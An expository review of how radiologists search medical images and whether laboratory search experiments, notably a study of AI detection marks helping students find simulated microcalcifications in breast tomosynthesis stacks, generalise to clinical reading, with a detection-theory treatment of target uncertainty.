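# Whether single-target laboratory search studies generalise to clinical radiology reading

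## How radiologists search images and how laboratory studies measure it

Radiologists diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound and computed tomography (CT). Much of this work is visual search. A lung nodule or an early breast cancer may occupy a tiny part of the image, and the radiologist has to find it before deciding what it is. Psychologists and imaging scientists have studied this kind of search for decades, mostly with tasks much simpler than clinical reading. In a typical experiment, researchers tell observers what to look for (the target), put one target or none in each case, and make half the cases abnormal. A case is all the images from one patient examination that a reader judges together. In the clinic, readers do not know in advance what they will find, a patient may have several abnormalities, and serious disease is rare in screening.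 How far results from single-target experiments apply to the clinic matters in practice because researchers use the same designs to test software that marks suspicious spots for radiologists.

Radiologists have more to search than they once did. A chest X-ray is one picture, while a chest CT can be a stack of 1,000 slices that the reader scrolls through one at a time. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* (Williams and Drew, 2019) cites a calculation that nodules of 4 to 10 mm make up 0.01% or less of the volume of a typical chest CT. Sharp vision covers only a small region around the point of gaze, and nobody looks directly at the whole scan. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports a study in which radiologists searched on average 26% of the lung tissue, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules. Experts know where disease tends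 to occur, and they look at less of the image as they gain experience.

Radiologists get a lot of information from their first glance at an image. Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too short for the eyes to move, and the radiologists classified about 70% correctly. After the first glance, radiologists inspect the image more slowly. In lung CT, some readers are "drillers", who hold their gaze on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack, and others are "scanners", who look all over each slice and move through the stack slowly.

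### One mammogram and one laboratory trial

In US breast cancer screening, for example, the most common examination is now digital breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray method that produces a stack of thin slices through the breast. The radiologist looks for anything that suggests cancer, such as a mass, tiny specks of calcium (microcalcifications) or distorted tissue. Usually there is nothing to find. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports 3,018 cancers in 458,175 examinations, or 6.6 per thousand. In about 87% of the examinations, the woman had had a mammogram one to two years before, so there are normally older images for comparison. The radiologist assigns a category on a standard scale, BI-RADS, and the woman either goes back to routine screening or returns for more tests.

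In *Greater benefits of deep learning-based computer-aided detection systems for finding small signals*, Klein, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) tested 16 undergraduates. Each trial began with a cropped picture of the target, such as a mass, and an instruction to look for it. After staring at a cross for one second, the student scrolled through 64 slices of a simulated breast for as long as they liked, while the picture of the target stayed at the top of the screen. Students clicked on the target if they saw it. At the end of the trial, they rated their confidence from 1 (surely absent) to 8 (surely present).

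| | Screening examination | Trial in Klein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Any sign of cancer, in any form | A picture of the target, always in view |
| Number of targets | None, one or several | None or one |
| Prevalence (share of cases with the disease or target) | About 0.7% | 50% |
| Prior images | Usually | None |
| Clinical history | Age, family history, earlier biopsies | None |
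| Consequences | Recall, biopsy, possibly a missed cancer | None for a patient; the student earns course credit |
| Response | BI-RADS category and what to do next | A click and a rating |

Detection theorists call the student's task "signal known exactly" because the observer knows what the target looks like and, in some experiments, where it would be. Clinical reading involves signal uncertainty. Williams and Drew describe the radiologist's job as finding "an unspecified number of poorly defined abnormalities". Mammography is a fairly narrow example, since it concerns one organ and mainly one disease. *Radiologist's Perspective*, a set of slides by Choyke (2021), a radiologist at the US National Cancer Institute, lists factors in an ordinary reading: the referring physician's question, the main findings of the last report, incidental findings not to miss this time, and the length of the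 day's list.

Some differences make the laboratory task harder. The student has no medical training and no prior images or patient history to draw on. Mistakes also have different consequences. A radiologist who recalls too many women causes needless biopsies, and US rules require some auditing of outcomes after suspicious mammograms, according to the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Benchmarks for Screening Mammography*.

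### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the reader calls abnormal. Specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader calls normal. For tomosynthesis screening, Onega and colleagues found a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2%.

Both numbers depend on the criterion, which is the amount of evidence a reader requires before calling a case abnormal. Suppose a reader rates 100 abnormal and 100 normal cases from 1 to 4, with these invented counts:

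| Rating | Abnormal cases | Normal cases | Sensitivity if this rating or higher counts as "abnormal" | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (clearly abnormal) | 50 | 5 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 (clearly normal) | 5 | 50 | 100% | 0% |

A strict reader who acts only on a rating of 4 finds half the disease and raises few false alarms, while a lenient reader who acts on a rating of 2 or higher finds nearly all of it but recalls half the healthy patients. Their ratings are the same, so they are equally able to tell the two groups apart. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the share of normal cases wrongly called abnormal, with one point for each possible criterion. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one, with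 ties counting as half. The AUC for the table is 0.86, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Researchers favour the area under the ROC curve (AUC) in laboratory studies because it separates a reader's ability to detect targets from their criterion, meaning how willing they are to say yes. This is useful when the criterion might shift, as it tends to when targets become rare. But in the clinic a reader decides each case at a single criterion, so two readers with equal AUCs can send very different numbers of healthy women for more tests.

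None of these measures includes prevalence, but prevalence affects how likely a positive call is to be correct. In the US screening data, radiologists recall about 83 women per 1,000 examinations, and about six of the women recalled have cancer. If half the women screened had cancer and radiologists kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 92% of positive calls would be correct.

The term "sensitivity" can cause confusion. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that psychologists often use it for a measure of how well an observer separates the two groups, which is closer to what the AUC captures. Scoring can also mislead, because a rating of the whole case ignores location. Klein and colleagues count a rating of 5 or more on a trial with a target as a hit, even if the student was suspicious of the wrong spot. When a case has several abnormalities,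 a reader can find one, miss another and mark a harmless spot on the same images. Wolfe notes that free-response analysis, a separate branch of detection theory, is designed to handle this.

### Three ways to miss a target

A radiologist may miss an abnormality by never looking at it, or by looking at it and dismissing it. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tried to separate these possibilities in the 1970s by recording radiologists' eye movements while they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) gives the rule for classifying the misses. If the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule (one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length), the miss was a search error. If it came that close for less than 600 milliseconds, the miss was a recognition error,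 meaning the reader did not pick out the nodule from its surroundings. If it stayed longer, the miss was a decision error. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

The classification matters because the remedies differ. A box around a suspicious spot can draw a reader's attention to a place they would have skipped, but it may do much less for a reader who has already studied the spot and judged it harmless.

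The line between recognition and decision errors is not sharp, however. Wolfe puts it at about half a second and Williams and Drew at one second. Williams and Drew also describe work by Cain and colleagues, who recorded thousands of trials of a non-medical search task and estimated the cutoff from the data. Their estimate was about a quarter of the usual value, and they found little sign of two distinct kinds of error. A model in which evidence builds up during a look until it reaches a threshold fitted better. Klein and colleagues avoid the problem by merging the two categories, counting any miss in which the eyes reached the target as a recognition error.

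The remaining distinction, between looking and not looking, is firmer, but it depends on an assumption about how far from the point of gaze a person can see the target. That distance varies with the target, since a large mass is visible further out than a small speck. In one chest X-ray experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, detection of nodules fell by half when they lay 5 degrees from the point of gaze. Wu and Wolfe therefore distrust absolute figures for how much of an image a reader has covered, and trust comparisons between conditions more.

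In stacks of slices, Klein and colleagues count a target as looked at only if the gaze was also close in depth, within 3 slices of the centre of a microcalcification or 10 of the centre of a mass. Even then, "search error" covers both slices that the reader never looked at properly and slices that never appeared on the screen. Wu and Wolfe suspected that stacks would produce more search errors and fewer decision errors than flat X-rays, because slices remove confusing overlap but add a great deal to look through. Their evidence was only suggestive, and the 30/25/45 split should not be assumed to hold for CT or tomosynthesis.

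### Why researchers simplify

The first reason is that researchers know whether a simulated breast contains a lesion, because they decide whether to insert one. In the clinic, a radiologist who misses a cancer may never learn of it, and neither may a researcher who is watching. Onega and colleagues had to wait for 12 months of cancer records after each examination, and by their count radiologists missed about 13% of cancers. Wolfe gives 20–30%, citing work that re-examined earlier mammograms for cancers visible in retrospect. The clinical miss rate therefore depends on how researchers decide who had cancer at the time of the examination.

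The rarity of disease also makes laboratory studies difficult. At a rate of 6.6 cancers per thousand examinations, a reader would have to go through about 7,600 examinations to see 50 cancers. As Wolfe notes, radiologists read thousands of cases over a year and could not do so in an afternoon. Researchers therefore use an enriched set, in which the share of cases with disease is much higher than in the clinic.

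Simulation also lets a researcher vary one factor while holding the others constant. *Lesion detection in digital breast tomosynthesis* compared targets shown in a single slice with targets shown in the whole stack, for two target shapes and two ways of taking the images. No hospital archive could supply real tumours matched across these conditions. Eleven readers viewed 1,600 images.

Targets in laboratory studies vary less than those radiologists see in the clinic. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* used a single mass and a single calcification in all its images, because the software could generate no others at the time. Observers in such an experiment can learn one shape very well, which is a different skill from recognising cancer in its many forms.

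### Students and simulations, radiologists and patients

"Laboratory study" can mean two kinds of study. In the first, students or other non-experts search simulated images. Many such participants are available, and they will do many trials. Each of Klein and colleagues' students completed 640, not counting practice. The second is the reader study, in which several readers, normally radiologists, interpret the same set of cases, and the researchers know which cases are diseased. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives a usual size of 4 to 10 radiologists, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones. In a good reader study, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the images come from the relevant clinical population, the radiologists are typical of those who would read such images in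 practice, and nobody tells them the prevalence of disease. Developers often use reader studies to test AI meant to assist clinicians.

Some experiments fall between laboratory studies and clinical reading. In *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (2024), twelve radiologists each searched 56 simulated breast images, half of which contained a target. The participants were experts, but the lesions were artificial, and 56 trials is a small fraction of what a student will complete.

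A reader study is much closer to clinical practice than an experiment with students, but the two still differ. The case set is usually enriched, meaning that it has a higher proportion of abnormal cases than radiologists see in practice, and no patient's care depends on the readings. Radiologists may read differently when they know their readings won't affect a patient, a possibility known as the laboratory effect.

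### What a laboratory result can be a claim about

External validity is the extent to which a study's result holds for other readers, cases and settings. The usual statistical methods for reader studies treat both readers and cases as samples, so the result extends to similar readers and cases. Klein and colleagues used such a method, which supports conclusions about other students searching other breasts generated by the same simulator. Extending those conclusions to radiologists or to a clinic requires evidence from outside the experiment, and how much evidence is needed depends on what the experiment is supposed to show.

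A study may claim an absolute level of performance, such as readers finding 80% of the cancers or reaching an AUC of 0.86. This is the hardest kind of claim to generalise to clinical reading, because the experimenter chooses how difficult the cases are. In *Model-based image restoration targeting higher-dose digital mammography*, for example, the researchers first measured how faint a cluster of microcalcifications each reader could detect, then ran the main experiment at that contrast. The resulting percentage of correct answers describes performance at a difficulty fitted to each reader, not clinical accuracy.

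A claim about a difference between two conditions requires weaker assumptions. In the same study, digital restoration of the images raised correct answers by 6.0 percentage points. The task's artificial features were present with and without restoration, so some of their effect cancels out, but it cancels fully only if they affect both conditions equally. For instance, the task spared readers most of the searching, and better visibility might help more or less when readers must first find the spot. The researchers warn against treating the size of the gain as a gain in clinical accuracy. The direction of a difference may well generalise even when its size does not, though a strong enough factor omitted from the task can reverse the direction.

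The remaining kind of claim is about mechanism, or why readers succeed or fail. One such claim is that small specks are hard to see away from the point of gaze, so people scrolling through a stack of images miss them. Students and radiologists have the same kind of eyes, so there is good reason to expect a mechanism like this in both. But that doesn't show how many clinical misses it explains, since a radiologist may know better where to look, or may see the speck and decide it is harmless.

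## A single-target experiment with AI marks on simulated breast scans

Klein and colleagues tested where AI marks help most. They expected the marks, which were boxes around suspicious spots, to help most with small targets in a stack of slices, because people scrolling through a stack look directly at very little of it. They compared a small target with a large one, a full stack (3D) with a single slice (2D), and searching with marks against searching without. All 16 students completed all eight combinations.

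### The task with and without marks

The small target was a solid sphere 0.3 mm across that simulated one microcalcification and appeared in about 6 of the 64 slices. The large target was a mass about 7 mm across that ran through about 15 slices and faded into the tissue at its edges. At the student's viewing distance, the sphere covered 0.06 degrees of visual angle and the mass covered half a degree.

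On each trial, the simulated breast was equally likely to contain the target the student had just seen in the picture or no target. In a 3D trial, the student scrolled through the whole stack, starting from the top slice. In a 2D trial, the student saw only one slice. If there was a target, the slice went through its centre, so the student did not have to search for the right depth. Klein and colleagues used a single slice instead of an ordinary mammogram because a mammogram's different texture could itself have affected the results.

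When the AI marks were on, square boxes lay over the places where the software had found something suspicious. In a stack, a box stayed on the screen for 5 slices around a suspected calcification and 11 slices around a suspected mass. The students knew that the boxes were a computer's predictions. To learn how far to trust the boxes, they did 20 practice trials with marks for each kind of image and saw the right answer after each trial.

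Every student searched the same 160 simulated breasts both with and without marks. Half of the students had the marks first, and at least two weeks passed before any of them saw the same images again, so memory can't have helped much.

### How the AI chose its marks

Klein and colleagues trained four neural networks, one for each target in stacks and one for each target in single slices. Each network estimated the probability that each point in the image belonged to a target. The researchers kept the points above a threshold, joined neighbouring points into blobs, grouped blobs that lay close together and put one box on each group.

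To measure how well each network did alone, they used the size of its largest blob as its rating of the case. For calcifications, the AUC was a perfect 1.0 in stacks and 0.93 in single slices. For masses, it was only 0.74 in stacks and 0.70 in single slices.

The students saw the networks' boxes but not the probabilities. To make the marks equally reliable in every condition, the researchers adjusted the thresholds until each network had a box on the target in 31 of the 40 trials that contained one, so even the network with a perfect AUC left 9 targets unmarked. False boxes were also common. A stack with a calcification had five boxes on average and a stack with a mass had nearly eight, while single slices usually had about one. The researchers tried to stop the number of boxes from giving away the answer, but stacks with a calcification still had about one more box than stacks without.

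The AI also had an advantage that no clinical product has. On a calcification trial, the boxes came only from the network trained on that exact kind of calcification, in breasts from the same simulator. Clinical software has to look for every type of lesion at once, so it would probably have to show more false boxes to catch the same share of targets. Klein and colleagues do not include this among the many limits they list.

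### What the marks changed

In each pair of figures in the table, the first is without AI marks and the second is with them. An asterisk means the change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| | Calcification, 3D | Calcification, 2D | Mass, 3D | Mass, 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in AUC | +0.098* | +0.029 | +0.048 | +0.076* |
| Hits (share of targets) | 0.714 → 0.892* | 0.797 → 0.840 | 0.745 → 0.794 | 0.778 → 0.831 |
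| False alarms (share of empty cases) | 0.146 → 0.127 | 0.192 → 0.150 | 0.293 → 0.320 | 0.363 → 0.317 |
| Search errors (share of targets) | 0.197 → 0.070* | 0.056 → 0.017 | 0.071 → 0.036 | 0.028 → 0.009 |
| Recognition errors (share of targets) | 0.089 → 0.038 | 0.147 → 0.142 | 0.185 → 0.170 | 0.194 → 0.160 |
| Seconds per trial | 43.0 → 27.8* | 14.1 → 10.6* | 32.4 → 28.5 | 10.9 → 10.8 |
| Share of image near the gaze | 14% → 9%* | 58% → 44%* | 11% → 9%* | 45% → 41%* |

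The clearest gain was for the calcification in 3D. Students found 89% of the calcifications, up from 71%, and took about a third less time, with no more false alarms. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in AUC runs from 0.048 to 0.147, so the benefit could be modest or large but is unlikely to be zero. Search errors fell from about 20% of targets to 7%, which accounts for roughly 70% of the extra hits.

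In 2D the marks did little for the same target, changing the AUC by 0.029 (interval −0.026 to 0.084). The claim in the paper's title, that the benefit is greater in 3D, depends on the difference between the two gains. Klein and colleagues put that difference at 0.066 (p = 0.035), but their test was one-sided, meaning that it counted only chance differences in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have committed to a direction beforehand, as they had here. Still, the evidence that marks help people find specks in a stack is much stronger than the evidence that they help more in a stack than in a single slice.

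The results for the mass are harder to interpret. The marks improved the AUC in 2D. The 3D improvement (p = 0.048) was not significant after the correction, but the 2D and 3D gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.133). Klein and colleagues had predicted that marks would reduce recognition errors for masses in 2D, where the surrounding tissue can hide a mass that the student is looking straight at. These errors fell from 19% to 16%, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that a box on a spot the student already suspects may make them more confident. This would fit the results, since more confident ratings can raise the AUC even if nobody changes an answer from "absent" to "present".

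Klein and colleagues pool the targets that the AI marked with those it failed to mark, so their results can't show whether students missed more of the unmarked ones than they would have with no AI. This is a reasonable worry, because the students looked at less of the image when the marks were on. If they found every marked calcification in the stacks, they must also have answered "present" for about half of the unmarked ones to reach 89% overall. In some of those cases, the student may have suspected the wrong spot and been right by luck.

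### Why people miss small targets in a stack

Klein and colleagues propose an explanation with two parts, and they measured both. The first is that people see small things badly out of the corner of the eye. After the main experiment, the students stared at a cross while an image appeared for a fifth of a second, then judged whether a target was at a marked place 5 degrees away. Their average AUC was 0.86 for the mass and only 0.71 for the calcification.

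Second, people look directly at very little of a stack. Klein and colleagues counted everything within 2.5 degrees of a point of gaze as explored. By that measure, students looking for the calcification without marks explored 58% of a single slice but only 14% of a stack. Search errors also made up a larger share of the missed calcifications in stacks, at more than two-thirds compared with a little over a quarter in single slices.

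A box helps with this because it is easy to see from a distance. The boxes were 3.1 degrees wide, about fifty times the width of the speck. Their accuracy can't explain the larger gain in 3D, because the 3D boxes were less accurate. In stacks with a calcification, at most about one in five or six boxes could have been on the target, while in single slices most of them were. Checking five places is still much easier than searching 64 slices.

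Klein and colleagues also found that the students who explored the least of the stack gained the most from the marks, after allowing for how well each student could see the speck in their peripheral vision (r = −0.53, p = 0.036). This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence. They ran the analysis ten ways and reported the strongest correlation first. The average across the ten was −0.48, which falls just short of significance with 16 people. The students who explored least probably also had the most room to improve.

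Klein's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Search Errors in 3D Volumetric Images*, describes an experiment with six trained observers. They first took a test of how far from the point of gaze they could detect a small and a large target, and then estimated those distances themselves. They believed they could see both targets about equally far out, but the small one disappeared much sooner. When they searched stacks, they tended to stop once they had covered the flat area of the screen about as well as they would for a single image, even though someone who has looked at the top right corner on slice 5 has not looked at it on slice 40. People seem to stop before they have looked at most of the stack because they feel they have seen the whole picture, and that feeling seems to rest on a mistaken idea of how good their peripheral vision is.

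### Do radiologists make the same misses?

Klein and colleagues acknowledge several differences between their experiment and clinical reading. Their participants were students rather than experts, knew which target to look for and never had more than one to find. The calcification was a single speck, whereas real microcalcifications often come in clusters. The scans included no architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue that can be a sign of cancer. The students had no 2D view of the whole breast alongside the stack. The researchers add that fatigue and the rarity of cancer in screening might change the results.

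Klein and colleagues respond to the first of these limits by arguing that people miss specks in a stack because of how human eyes work, and that radiologists have the same eyes as everyone else. They therefore expect AI marks to help radiologists find microcalcifications in the clinic too.

The main support comes from *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets* (Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2021), which tested both computer models and people. The models found targets more accurately in 3D stacks than in 2D images, so the extra slices did contain useful information. People, however, often missed small targets in 3D that they found easily in 2D, though they had no such trouble with larger targets. Lago and colleagues then had twelve radiologists search simulated breast scans, and they also had high miss rates for small targets in 3D.

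This is good evidence that training doesn't remove the problem, but it doesn't show that radiologists have it to the same degree as students, or that marks would help them as much. The radiologists were also reading simulated breast scans in an experiment, so the result doesn't show that the effect extends to clinical work.

Another finding from the same study complicates the argument from shared eyesight. When Lago and colleagues told observers to search for longer, the observers missed 75% fewer small targets, with no rise in false positives. They had been stopping too early, apparently without knowing it. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, a news article on the study, people looked at about half of the search area but reported exploring more than 80%. Everyone has poor peripheral vision, but experience, time pressure or fear of missing a cancer could all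 affect when a person decides to stop. Klein suggests that experienced radiologists may have a more accurate idea of what they can see in the periphery, but has no measurements of this.

Radiologists do seem to stop with much of the stack unexamined. In the lung CT study that Wu and Wolfe describe, they searched only about a quarter of the lung, and Waite and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, cite another in which readers covered 69%. The difference may come from how wide an area each team counted as seen, but in both studies readers never looked directly at a good part of the lung. Klein estimates from typical reading times of two to three minutes that a radiologist could fix their gaze on at most 14 points per slice of a tomosynthesis scan. The students' 43 seconds allowed about two per slice. Radiologists may therefore explore more than the students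 did, although their few minutes usually have to cover more than one stack.

Ba, Shams and colleagues (2020), in *Search of low-contrast liver lesions in abdominal CT*, tracked the eyes of 20 readers, most of them radiology residents, as they searched real liver scans with one to five artificial lesions added. Readers who scrolled back and forth more often covered more of the liver, found more of the faint lesions and made fewer search errors. The link between exploring more and finding more targets therefore also holds for medically trained readers, with real anatomy in the background and several targets in a case. Experience did not guarantee thorough scrolling, as the most senior reader, with 17 years in abdominal CT, was in the group that changed direction least.

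Some other comparisons of novices and radiologists also support the reply. In *Computational assessment of visual search strategies in volumetric medical images*, Wen, Aizenman and colleagues (2016) studied which features of a stack draw the eye as people scroll. They got similar results from 23 untrained people looking for the letter T in imitation lung scans and from 19 radiologists. In *Satisfaction of search*, untrained participants and radiologists looked for faint faces hidden in forest scenes, and both groups tended to stop searching too soon after finding a first face.

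But novices and experts do not always behave alike. Williams and Drew describe an experiment by Nakashima and colleagues on lung nodules near the start of a stack, which might be easy to miss because blood vessels and other structures appear at the same moment. The nodule's position made a difference to novices but not to experts. In another study they describe, of brain scans, novices mostly looked at whatever stood out, while experts spent longer on areas that were medically important but inconspicuous. Radiologists have the same eyes as novices, which is a reason to expect similar results, but someone still has to check each case. Lago and colleagues checked whether radiologists also miss specks in a stack, but they did not test the benefit of AI marks, which is what Klein and colleagues measured. A radiologist might follow the boxes less than a student does, or dismiss the false ones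 faster.

### The 2D view that radiologists already have

The lack of a 2D view may be the most serious limit. In the clinic, radiologists read a tomosynthesis stack together with either an ordinary mammogram or a synthesised 2D image, which software makes by flattening the stack into one picture. A speck visible on a few slices out of 64 can then be visible in a single image that takes seconds to search.

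Klein, Lago, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *A 2D synthesized image improves the 3D search for foveated visual systems*, tested how much this helps. The observers were five graduate students, including the first author. They searched for a speck or a mass in stacks of 100 slices of computer-generated noise, in synthesised 2D images, and in stacks preceded by the 2D image. In the last condition, observers could mark anything suspicious in the 2D image by clicking on it, which left a circle that stayed on the screen as they scrolled through the stack.

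Adding the 2D image to the stack raised the AUC by 0.097 for the two targets combined. Search errors for the speck fell by 28 percentage points, and trials took about 12 seconds less. Hits for the mass did not increase significantly. The AI marks had a very similar effect for students looking for specks in a stack. The similarity in AUC gains is partly a coincidence, since the tasks and images differed, but in both experiments people had an aid that showed them where to look, and they missed fewer specks.

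If the 2D view already serves this purpose in the clinic, AI marks may help much less. Klein and colleagues accept this and say the marks might offer radiologists little beyond faster reading. Neither experiment gave the same people both aids, so the results don't show how much of the 0.098 gain would remain.

The 2D view may work less well in practice than it did in that experiment. Klein, Lago and colleagues made their 2D images by sharpening the stack and then keeping the brightest value at each position, which suits small bright specks very well. Commercial software may not bring them out in the same way. The background noise also looked nothing like breast tissue, which can hide specks when a whole breast is flattened into one picture. On the images radiologists use, AI marks might still catch specks that the 2D view misses. Testing this would take an experiment in which radiologists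 always have the stack and the 2D view, and have the marks half the time.

### The limits that shared eyesight leaves

The argument about eyesight concerns the people in the experiment, so it has no bearing on most of the other limits, which concern the task.

Klein and colleagues argue that their findings should also apply to clusters of microcalcifications. Earlier measurements showed that clusters, like single specks, are hard to see away from the point of gaze, so readers should miss them for the same reason and AI marks should help. That is plausible, but a reader who notices one speck can find the rest, so an experiment with a lone speck probably overstates how often people would miss a cluster. Klein and colleagues offer no similar argument for architectural distortion, which is a pattern in the tissue rather than a spot. Their results don't show how well people see it in peripheral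 vision or how well an AI could mark it.

The boxes were easier to use because each case had at most one target. A student who found the speck under one box could stop there and ignore the other four. A radiologist has to check those too, so the 15 seconds the students saved may not carry over to clinical reading.

The students also knew exactly what to look for. The experiment with the 2D view relaxed this condition a little by having observers look for a speck and a mass at the same time. They still made many search errors on specks in the stack, so this kind of miss also occurs when people don't know which target is coming. But they only had to look for two shapes that they had practised on, which is a much narrower task than looking for any sign of cancer.

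Knowing the target can also affect how people search. In *When to Drill and When to Scan*, Zhang and Eckstein (2026) had 12 observers search stacks both by drilling, with their gaze held still, and by scanning, looking around each slice. Drilling worked better for large targets when time was short, and scanning worked better for small targets when there was plenty of time. A student who has just seen a picture of a speck can choose the method that suits specks, but no single method is best for a radiologist who is looking for specks, masses and distortions in the same stack.

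## What detection theory predicts when the target is known and alone

Detection theory can be used to calculate how much it helps an observer to know what to look for and, sometimes, where. Vision scientists and engineers adapted the theory to medical images partly to compare scanners and image-processing software without recruiting radiologists for every test. They use model observers, programs that take an image and return a number for how strongly it suggests a target. Researchers including Arthur Burgess, Harrison Barrett, Kyle Myers, Miguel Eckstein and Craig Abbey built these models. One of them, the ideal observer, uses all the information in the image, so its performance is the upper limit for any reader.

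### What the observer knows beforehand

*Effect of image compression for model and human observers in signal-known-statistically tasks* (Eckstein, Pham and Abbey, 2002) distinguishes three tasks, listed here from least to most realistic.

| Task | The target | What the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal known exactly (SKE) | Looks the same in every case | What it looks like |
| Signal known exactly but variable (SKEV) | Changes in size or shape from case to case | What it would look like in this case |
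| Signal known statistically (SKS) | Changes in size or shape from case to case | Only the range of possible targets |

An observer can do any of these tasks with or without being told where to look. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, describe this uncertainty about location by the number of positions where the lesion might be, which is one in a known-location task. *Constructing efficient channels for ideal observers using the conjugate gradient method* (2026) applies the same distinction to the background, which can be fixed or vary at random. In these terms, the students Klein and colleagues tested had a known target, an unknown location and a variable background.

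A target that is "known statistically" comes from a defined set of possibilities. Clinical uncertainty is greater, because nobody has a complete list of what might turn up on a chest CT. Even when the target is known exactly, an observer may not be able to use everything the experimenter tells them. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* explains an irregularity in how well people detect patterns by assuming that the visual system always has slight uncertainty about position.

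### The cost of more places to check

Suppose the reader scores each place in an image by how much it looks like the target. For normal tissue, the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At the target, they follow the same curve shifted up by an amount called d′ ("d prime"). With a d′ of 2, the target looks suspicious on average, but sometimes looks less suspicious than healthy tissue.

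Suppose a reader has M places to check, at most one of which contains the target. Theorists call each place a channel. A channel can also be a possible appearance, so a reader looking for two kinds of lesion in one place has two channels. Under the maximum rule, the reader rates the whole case by its most suspicious channel. The best possible rule would combine the evidence from all the channels, but *Detection of noisy visual targets* (Swensson and Judy, 1981) cites work by Nolte and Jaarsma which found that the maximum rule performs nearly as well.

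To find the AUC, take one abnormal case and one normal case. Together they have 2M channels, one with a target and 2M − 1 without. Let p be the probability that the target's channel has the highest value of all:

p = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(2M−1) dx

φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of x. For each value x the target might produce, the integral multiplies the probability of x by the chance that all the other channels fall below x, and adds up the results. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* gives an integral of the same form for picking one signal out of several alternatives.

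If the target does not have the highest value, one of the 2M − 1 empty channels does, and each is equally likely. Of these, M − 1 are in the abnormal case, which then still gets the higher rating. Therefore:

AUC = p + (1 − p)(M − 1)/(2M − 1)

For a d′ of 2, the results are:

| Places to check (M) | Target has the highest value (p) | Abnormal case wins because of an empty place | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
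| 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

With 100 places, the AUC falls to 0.62, even though the target is just as visible as before and the reader checks every place perfectly. The loss comes entirely from the extra chances for normal tissue to look like disease.

The third column shows how a reader can be right about the case but wrong about the location. With ten places, more than a quarter of the AUC comes from pairs in which the most suspicious spot was healthy tissue in the abnormal case. Eskew, Stromeyer and colleagues (1991), in *Detection uncertainty and the facilitation of chromatic detection by luminance contours*, call these "spurious hits" when the reader answers yes or no. A reader who calls a case abnormal whenever any place scores above 2 will catch 50% of targets with one place to check and 59% with ten. False alarms also rise, from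 2% to 21%, so the reader hasn't become better at seeing targets. A reader strict enough to bring false alarms back down to 2% would catch only 22% of targets.

Some studies avoid this problem by asking readers for a location. Lin and Gifford use a localization ROC curve, which counts a hit only if the reader marks a spot close enough to the lesion. Under the maximum rule, the area under that curve is p, so the reader with ten places would score 0.56 instead of 0.77. Both scores describe the same performance, so a comparison between studies has to account for which one each study used.

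### How well the maximum rule predicts people

Swensson and Judy tested the rule on images made to resemble CT scans. Each image showed a ring with eight possible positions, and half of the images had a dark disc at one of them. Six observers judged whether the disc was there, first with the position pointed out and then without. Their average d′ was 1.54 when they knew the position. The rule predicted from this that their detectability, on the same scale, would fall to 0.74 with eight possible positions, and it fell to 0.76. The rule slightly overestimated how well they would locate the discs, predicting that they would pick the right position for 57% of the targets, but they did so for 52%.

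In a second experiment, with five observers, the rule underestimated the loss from having two positions instead of one, predicting 1.33 when the result was 1.18. For eight positions the prediction was again close, at 0.82 against an observed 0.79.

The rule did not predict the observers' baseline performance, so the researchers had to measure how well people could see the disc before working out how much uncertainty would impair detection. A detector that used all the information at a known position would have had a d′ of 2.64. The researchers also chose conditions that suited the rule, with a few separate positions, nearly independent noise and unlimited viewing time.

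Davis, Kramer and Graham (1983), in *Uncertainty about spatial frequency, spatial position, or contrast of visual patterns*, found that people were worse at detecting a patch of stripes when they were unsure of its position or of how fine the stripes were, but not when they were unsure of its contrast. This makes sense if people detect faint and strong versions of a pattern through the same channel, so that uncertainty about contrast gives them nothing extra to check. By the same reasoning, a radiologist's detection should suffer little from not knowing how faint a nodule will be, and more from not knowing whether to look for a nodule or a fracture.

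A change in uncertainty can also fit the data without being the cause. Eskew and colleagues studied a flash of light that gave a faint coloured spot a clear edge and roughly halved the intensity at which people could detect it. A drop in the number of channels (M), from 9 for one observer and 4 for the other to 1 or 2, would have explained the improvement. But if that were the cause, the benefit should have largely disappeared from yes-or-no answers once the researchers corrected for guessing, and it did not.

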